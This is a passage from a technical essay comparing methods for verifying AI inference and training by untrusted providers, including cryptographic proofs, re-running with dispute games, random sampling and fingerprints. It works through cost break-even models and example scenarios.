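| Secrecy of the weights | None | None | Leaks a little each time | Hidden | Leaks a little each time | None towards the checker |
| Numerical format | 32-bit floating point, fixed order | 32-bit floating point, with error limits | Integers | Integers, from a 4-bit model | Floating point, with a tolerance | Floating point, with a tolerance |

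The figures in the rows marked † are not directly comparable because they measure the provider's extra work against different ordinary runs. The baseline for Verde and TAO was a 32-bit run, which is slower than the 16-bit run most providers use. For Sable it was Solberg's own integer software, and the factor of 50 rises to about 90 when the baseline is SGLang's 8-bit version. Anthropic also used an 8-bit baseline for FlashProve, but with a different model, software and hardware.

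An overhead can be low because the baseline is slow. Solberg reports an overhead of 17 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 53 for the dense Qwen3-32B. Solberg's software takes 201 milliseconds to write a token with the mixture-of-experts model and 38 with the dense one, although the dense model uses about ten times as many weights per token. Measured against only the time taken to read the prompt, the overhead for the mixture-of-experts model is 41.

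The methods also check different amounts of work. TAO's figure of 0.003 is for predicting one token, and a FlashProve proof covers one token by default, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Xia and colleagues, who collected published performance figures for nine proof systems, warn that these figures were also measured with different security levels, number formats and text lengths. A single source can also be inconsistent. In an example from noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the published figures imply a factor of 75 but the text gives 1,000.

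### When a proof saves work

Despite these differences, a simple model shows when a proof is cheaper than re-running the job. Let c be the cost of one ordinary run and k the extra cost of proving it, as a multiple of c. With a proof, the total cost is

c(1 + k) + V

where V is the cost of verifying the proof. If n checkers re-run the job instead, they and the provider all have to use reproducible software, which adds a fraction d to each run. The total is then

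c(1 + d)(1 + n) + E

where E is the expected cost of disputes. E is usually small. If one result in a thousand leads to a dispute and each dispute costs two runs, E is 0.002 runs.

Leaving out V and E, the two methods cost the same when

1 + k = (1 + d)(1 + n), or n = (k − d) / (1 + d)

The table gives this break-even number of checkers for several values of k and d:

| | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.58 |
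|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| k = 45 | 45 | 41 | 28 |
| k = 90 | 90 | 82 | 57 |
| k = 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 633 |

Solberg measured k = 45 for a proof that covers four texts of 4,096 tokens each. When d is small, a proof with that overhead saves work only if about 45 or more parties would otherwise re-run the job. Slower reproducible software lowers that threshold, to 28 with RepOps' best inference result of d = 0.58.

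Verification raises the break-even number again. Checking the proof of four texts takes 26.8 seconds on one processor core. Assuming a core costs $0.10 an hour, compared with $2.50 for the GPU, each verification costs about 0.19 times as much as a run. If all n parties verify the proof, the break-even number at d = 0 becomes 45 / 0.81, or about 56.

Checkers can also save work by reading the finished reply in a single pass, as in Gensyn's system. Solberg's software reads 4,096 tokens in about 1.3 seconds, and proving a text of that length takes 92.5 seconds. About 71 checkers could therefore re-check the text in the same total computing time as one proof.

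The number n should count only parties who wouldn't accept anyone else's check. A thousand users who all trust the same auditor need one re-run. But if 200 people have bet on an open model's answer and none of them trusts the others, having everyone re-run the model brings the total to 201 runs. A proof that all of them verify takes as much compute as 46 + 200 × 0.19, or 84 runs. Proofs make even more sense for blockchains, where thousands of nodes would otherwise repeat every transaction, but very few prompts have that many independent checkers.

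The client can also pay a provider it already trusts. If one checker re-runs every job, checking doubles the cost, so an untrusted provider is worth using only if it charges less than half as much as a trusted one. With a proof at k = 45, it would have to charge less than a forty-sixth as much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that decentralized AI needs more rigorous cost comparisons of this kind with centralized services.

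Secret weights can matter more than total cost. Outside checkers can't re-run a model without its weights, so a proof may be the best choice even when only one client wants it.

### Proving a random sample

A provider can lower the average cost by proving only some of its replies. The order of the steps matters:

1. The provider answers each request as usual and signs a receipt with hashes of the prompt, the reply and the random seed.
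2. At regular intervals, it publishes a Merkle root over all its receipts. Each client checks that its own receipt is included, which takes 20 hashes for a million replies.
3. A random number that nobody could have predicted selects 5% of the receipts.
4. The provider has to prove those replies by a deadline. If a proof is missing, the reply counts as false.

If the provider knew the selection before publishing the root, it could answer those requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

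At k = 45, proving a random 5% of replies adds an average of 2.25 model runs per reply (0.05 × 45), while re-running the same sample adds 0.05. In Solberg's tests, with four texts per proof, running the model cost about 0.1 cents per text, so the random proofs would add about 0.22 cents per text.

These figures exclude the overhead of serving every reply in a form that someone can check later. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's integer software takes about 26% longer per token than SGLang's 8-bit version. The provider has to accept this slowdown on every reply because it doesn't know which ones it will have to prove. Reproducible floating-point software has a similar overhead, d, on every reply.

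The table shows what happens as the sample gets smaller. The last column assumes that honest providers never fail a check.

| Share checked | Extra runs per reply, with proofs | Extra runs per reply, with re-runs | False replies for a 95% chance of getting caught | Minimum penalty, relative to the gain from one false reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 0.05 | 59 | 20 |
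| 1% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,000 |

A provider that uses a cheaper model for thousands of customers will soon get caught, even if only 1% of replies are checked. But if it falsifies just one valuable reply, it has a 95% chance of escaping detection when 5% of replies are checked. Even if the proofs are almost impossible to forge, they don't protect a client whose reply isn't checked.

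Random checks work only if the provider has something to lose. A large cloud company has contracts, a reputation and assets that a court could seize. An anonymous provider without a deposit can cheat until it gets caught and then come back under another name. A penalty may also fail to deter a provider that is close to bankruptcy, or one that gains more from a single false reply than its deposit is worth.

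Anchuri and colleagues suggest that clients could pay only for replies that pass a check. This is a weak penalty on its own. If a client checks 5% of replies and withholds the fee for each false one it finds, the provider loses on average 5% of the fees for its false replies. Cheating is still profitable if it saves the provider more than that.

Re-running the sample takes much less computation than proving it, so the main reasons to use a proof are that the provider can keep its weights secret and that anyone can check the result. A failed re-run, by contrast, is only the auditor's word against the provider's. If the model is open, a dispute game can settle such disagreements, so a proof is usually unnecessary.

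### Conditions for each method

The comparison suggests the following conditions for choosing a method:

- **Re-running with a dispute game** suits jobs where at least one independent party has the hardware and may see the weights and data, and where the client can wait for that party to check.
- **Proving every result** makes sense if the weights must stay secret, if dozens of parties would otherwise repeat the job, or if one false result could do more damage than any penalty would cover.
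- **Random checks** are enough when there are many results of small value and the provider has more to lose than it could gain. Proofs are worth the extra cost here only if nobody else may see the weights or the parties can't agree on an auditor.
- **Fingerprints and sampled paths** suit clients who are mainly worried about a cheaper model and can accept that a more careful form of cheating might succeed.

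Four examples show how these conditions work in practice.

### A chat reply from an open model

Suppose a client sends a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B. On Solberg's GPU, running the model costs about 0.13 cents and proving the result costs 6.4 cents. The client would also have to download 135 MiB and spend 19 seconds checking it.

An auditor who re-runs a random 1% of replies is a better choice. The auditor needs a GPU, but the client doesn't. If the provider can't use reproducible software, a TOPLOC fingerprint lets the auditor allow for rounding differences. Sampled paths would let the client make its own checks with very little computing power, but it would have to download a few megabytes each time.

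A proof would be worth the cost if the reply turned out to matter, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. The provider can make the proof later, but only if it generated the original reply with the integer model and kept the seed, so it has to decide in advance which replies it might need to prove. The choice would also change if k fell to about 1, because a proof would then cost no more than a second run.

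### A reply from a model with secret weights

Of the six methods in the table, only FlashProve suits a secret model. Outsiders can't re-run such a model or use TOPLOC on it, and sampled paths would gradually reveal its weights. Each FlashProve proof adds the equivalent of 72 to 94 model runs, so proving a random 5% of requests would add 3.6 to 4.7 runs per request on average. Proving 1% would add less than one, which seems more realistic for a company that serves millions of people.

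Random proofs should work reasonably well here, because a company that develops large models has a lot to lose if it gets caught cheating. They could also be useful to governments, and Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify whether companies comply with requirements to pace AI development.

Re-running would be the better choice if the developer gave the weights to an auditor under contract and clients trusted that auditor. Checking a 1% sample would then take about 0.01 runs per request, down from 0.72 or more. A client who trusts the chip's manufacturer could use trusted hardware, which also takes much less computation than a proof. If the exact wording matters, none of the six methods fits well. FlashProve's test for whole replies is too loose, and Sable leaks the weights.

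### A payment that nobody can reverse

Suppose a model reads an insurance claim and its answer releases $10,000. The payer can't recover the money, so the check has to come before the payment. A random 5% check would be a poor choice because it would miss a false answer 95% of the time, and deterring one would take a provider deposit of more than $200,000. A fingerprint isn't enough either, because someone who stands to gain $10,000 can afford to look for a way around it.

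A proof of this one answer costs little compared with the payment. For an open model, Sable could provide one within two minutes for a few cents. The payer should probably also have someone re-run the model, which adds a fraction of a cent and gives some protection against a bug in the proof software.

If the weights are secret and the decision is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", FlashProve's default setting meets the payer's needs. The whole claim and the instructions must together fit into 1,024 tokens, and the payment rule must use the model's most likely token.

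Both kinds of proof are far too large for an Ethereum contract to check, so blockchain payments would still require someone the parties trust to hold the money and verify the proof. A compressed version of Sable's proofs could remove this requirement.

A valid proof wouldn't show that the model's input was true, as in Gensyn's oil-price example. Allen and colleagues explain that even an oracle, a service that brings outside data to a blockchain, can ensure only that the data came from a particular website, not that the website is right.

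If the recipient can wait about a week and the weights are open, a dispute game on Ethereum is a reasonable alternative. If the design uses proofs, the provider has to produce one only when someone challenges the result. But the payer has to be sure someone will check the result. The payer could hire a challenger for the price of one run, which is small compared with a $10,000 payment.

### A month-long training run

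The difference in cost is much larger for training. Xia and colleagues give an overhead of about 1,000 times for LoRA fine-tuning. At that rate, proving a 30-day run on the same hardware would take more than 80 years. The provider could finish in a month by using a thousand times as much hardware, but few clients would pay for that.

If the client can share the data, it should hire a second provider and use a dispute game such as Verde. RepOps adds 67% overhead when training Llama-1B on an A100, so the two runs together take about as much compute as 3.3 ordinary runs. At k = 1,000, a proof would save work only if about 600 parties wanted to repeat the training.

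The second provider can avoid adding a month to the wait by training at the same time as the first, or by starting from the first provider's saved checkpoints and re-running many stretches at once. With enough machines to run 100 stretches in parallel, re-running takes about seven hours at normal speed, or 12 with RepOps. If re-running each stretch from its starting checkpoint produces the next checkpoint, the whole run is correct. In a dispute, each provider has to repeat a little over a day and a half of ordinary training if they keep 20 checkpoints.

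Re-running only a random sample of stretches would take less computation but would probably miss a single false one. Sampling is better suited to cases where the provider has a large deposit and the client is mainly worried about skipped work, since a provider would have to falsify many stretches to save much money by skipping training.

If the data were secret, the client could not use the second provider. If the client is paying for performance, it could instead accept a proof of the finished model's score, as in zkLLMPoT. If it needs to know which data the provider used, the most promising approach is to record the whole run and prove a random sample of steps, but no one has yet built such a system for large models.
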